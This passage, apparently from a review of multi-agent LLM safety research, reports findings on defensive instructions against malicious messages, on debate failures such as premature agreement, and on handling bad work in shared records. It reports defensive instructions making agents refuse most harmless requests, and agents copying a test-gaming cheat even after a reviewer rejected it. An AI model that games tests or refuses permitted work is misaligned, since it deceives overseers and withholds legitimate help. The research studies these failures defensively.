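| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the laboratory safer but also made agents refuse many harmless requests. One version of GPT-4o accepted 92% of harmless requests with no defence and only 17% with the active instruction. The vaccines did not increase these refusals on average, so the "tax" in the title came from the general instructions. Perhaps this is because an example shows an agent what a malicious message looks like, while a general warning makes anything unusual seem suspicious.

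With 180 runs per defence, the difference between the passive vaccine and no defence could be due to chance, but the active vaccine's benefit is clearer. Accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, and all the models are old. The method is still worth copying, because testing only the attacks would have missed the instructions' effect on cooperation.

### Ignored corrections and premature agreement

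Filtering messages can't help a group of agents that ignores the corrections that get through. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified the errors in 3,211 failed debates between agents as problems with reasoning, communication, agreement, correction, coordination, or the use of tools and evidence. A debate could have several kinds of error. Agents failed to correct a mistake in 94.9% of the failed debates, and 83.4% had problems with how the group reached agreement.

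Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, but premature agreement appeared in 71% of failed debates and only 20% of successful ones. This difference partly follows from the definition of failure, since a group that ends with the wrong answer has failed to correct it. Successful debates were also labelled with the outcome hidden, which may not have been true of the failed ones.

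Groups that agreed too early later ignored a correction 16.5% of the time, 1.6 times as often as other groups at the same stage. Groups also suppressed a correct minority answer more often than they adopted one (13.5% of debates versus 5.8%).

A filter that scores messages by how well they match the group's view would make this worse, because a correction to a shared mistake never matches it. It is safer to let an objection through if it cites evidence, and to require someone to check that evidence before the group can finish. Letting agents search for evidence also helps directly. On two sets of questions, it cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

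### Labelling, correcting or removing a bad example

A filter will miss some bad work, which other agents can then read in a shared record and copy. The operator can label, correct or remove the bad work.

Labelling messages gives little protection on its own. In Vaid's experiments, many agents cheated even after seeing a reviewer reject the same cheat. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that the record was only for information reduced copying from 86% to 80%. Gong et al. found that relabelling a colleague's draft as "unverified tool output" made no detectable difference to how often the draft misled the next agent.

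Corrections work better if they identify the exact problem, so whoever writes them has to know what went wrong. When Vaid added a note to the record saying that one test was wrong, copying roughly halved in two models. Among GPT-4.1 agents, 44% copied the cheat with the note and 86% without it, and among GPT-5.6 Terra agents the shares were 32% and 61%. The note had little effect on GPT-5.6 Luna. Gong and colleagues found that pointing to the exact error in a draft helped most, a general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place didn't help.

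Removing the example should keep agents that haven't read it from copying it, but Vaid notes that nobody has yet tested whether removing a rejected cheat stops the spread. Agents that have already read the example can still copy it, so the operator should also restart them with a fresh context. Removal can also delete useful information, such as the fact that a test is faulty. Without that information, the next agent may waste hours on the test or invent the same cheat.

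For a cheat or a dangerous command, the best option is probably to replace the working code with a short correction, such as "Test 4 expects the wrong answer. Report it and move on." The original can go into a log that only investigators and monitors can read. For an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong date, correcting the entry is enough, and agents can keep the rest of the work. If nobody knows yet whether the work is bad, the operator can hold it back until it has been checked. Vaid recommends that systems mark code as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see.
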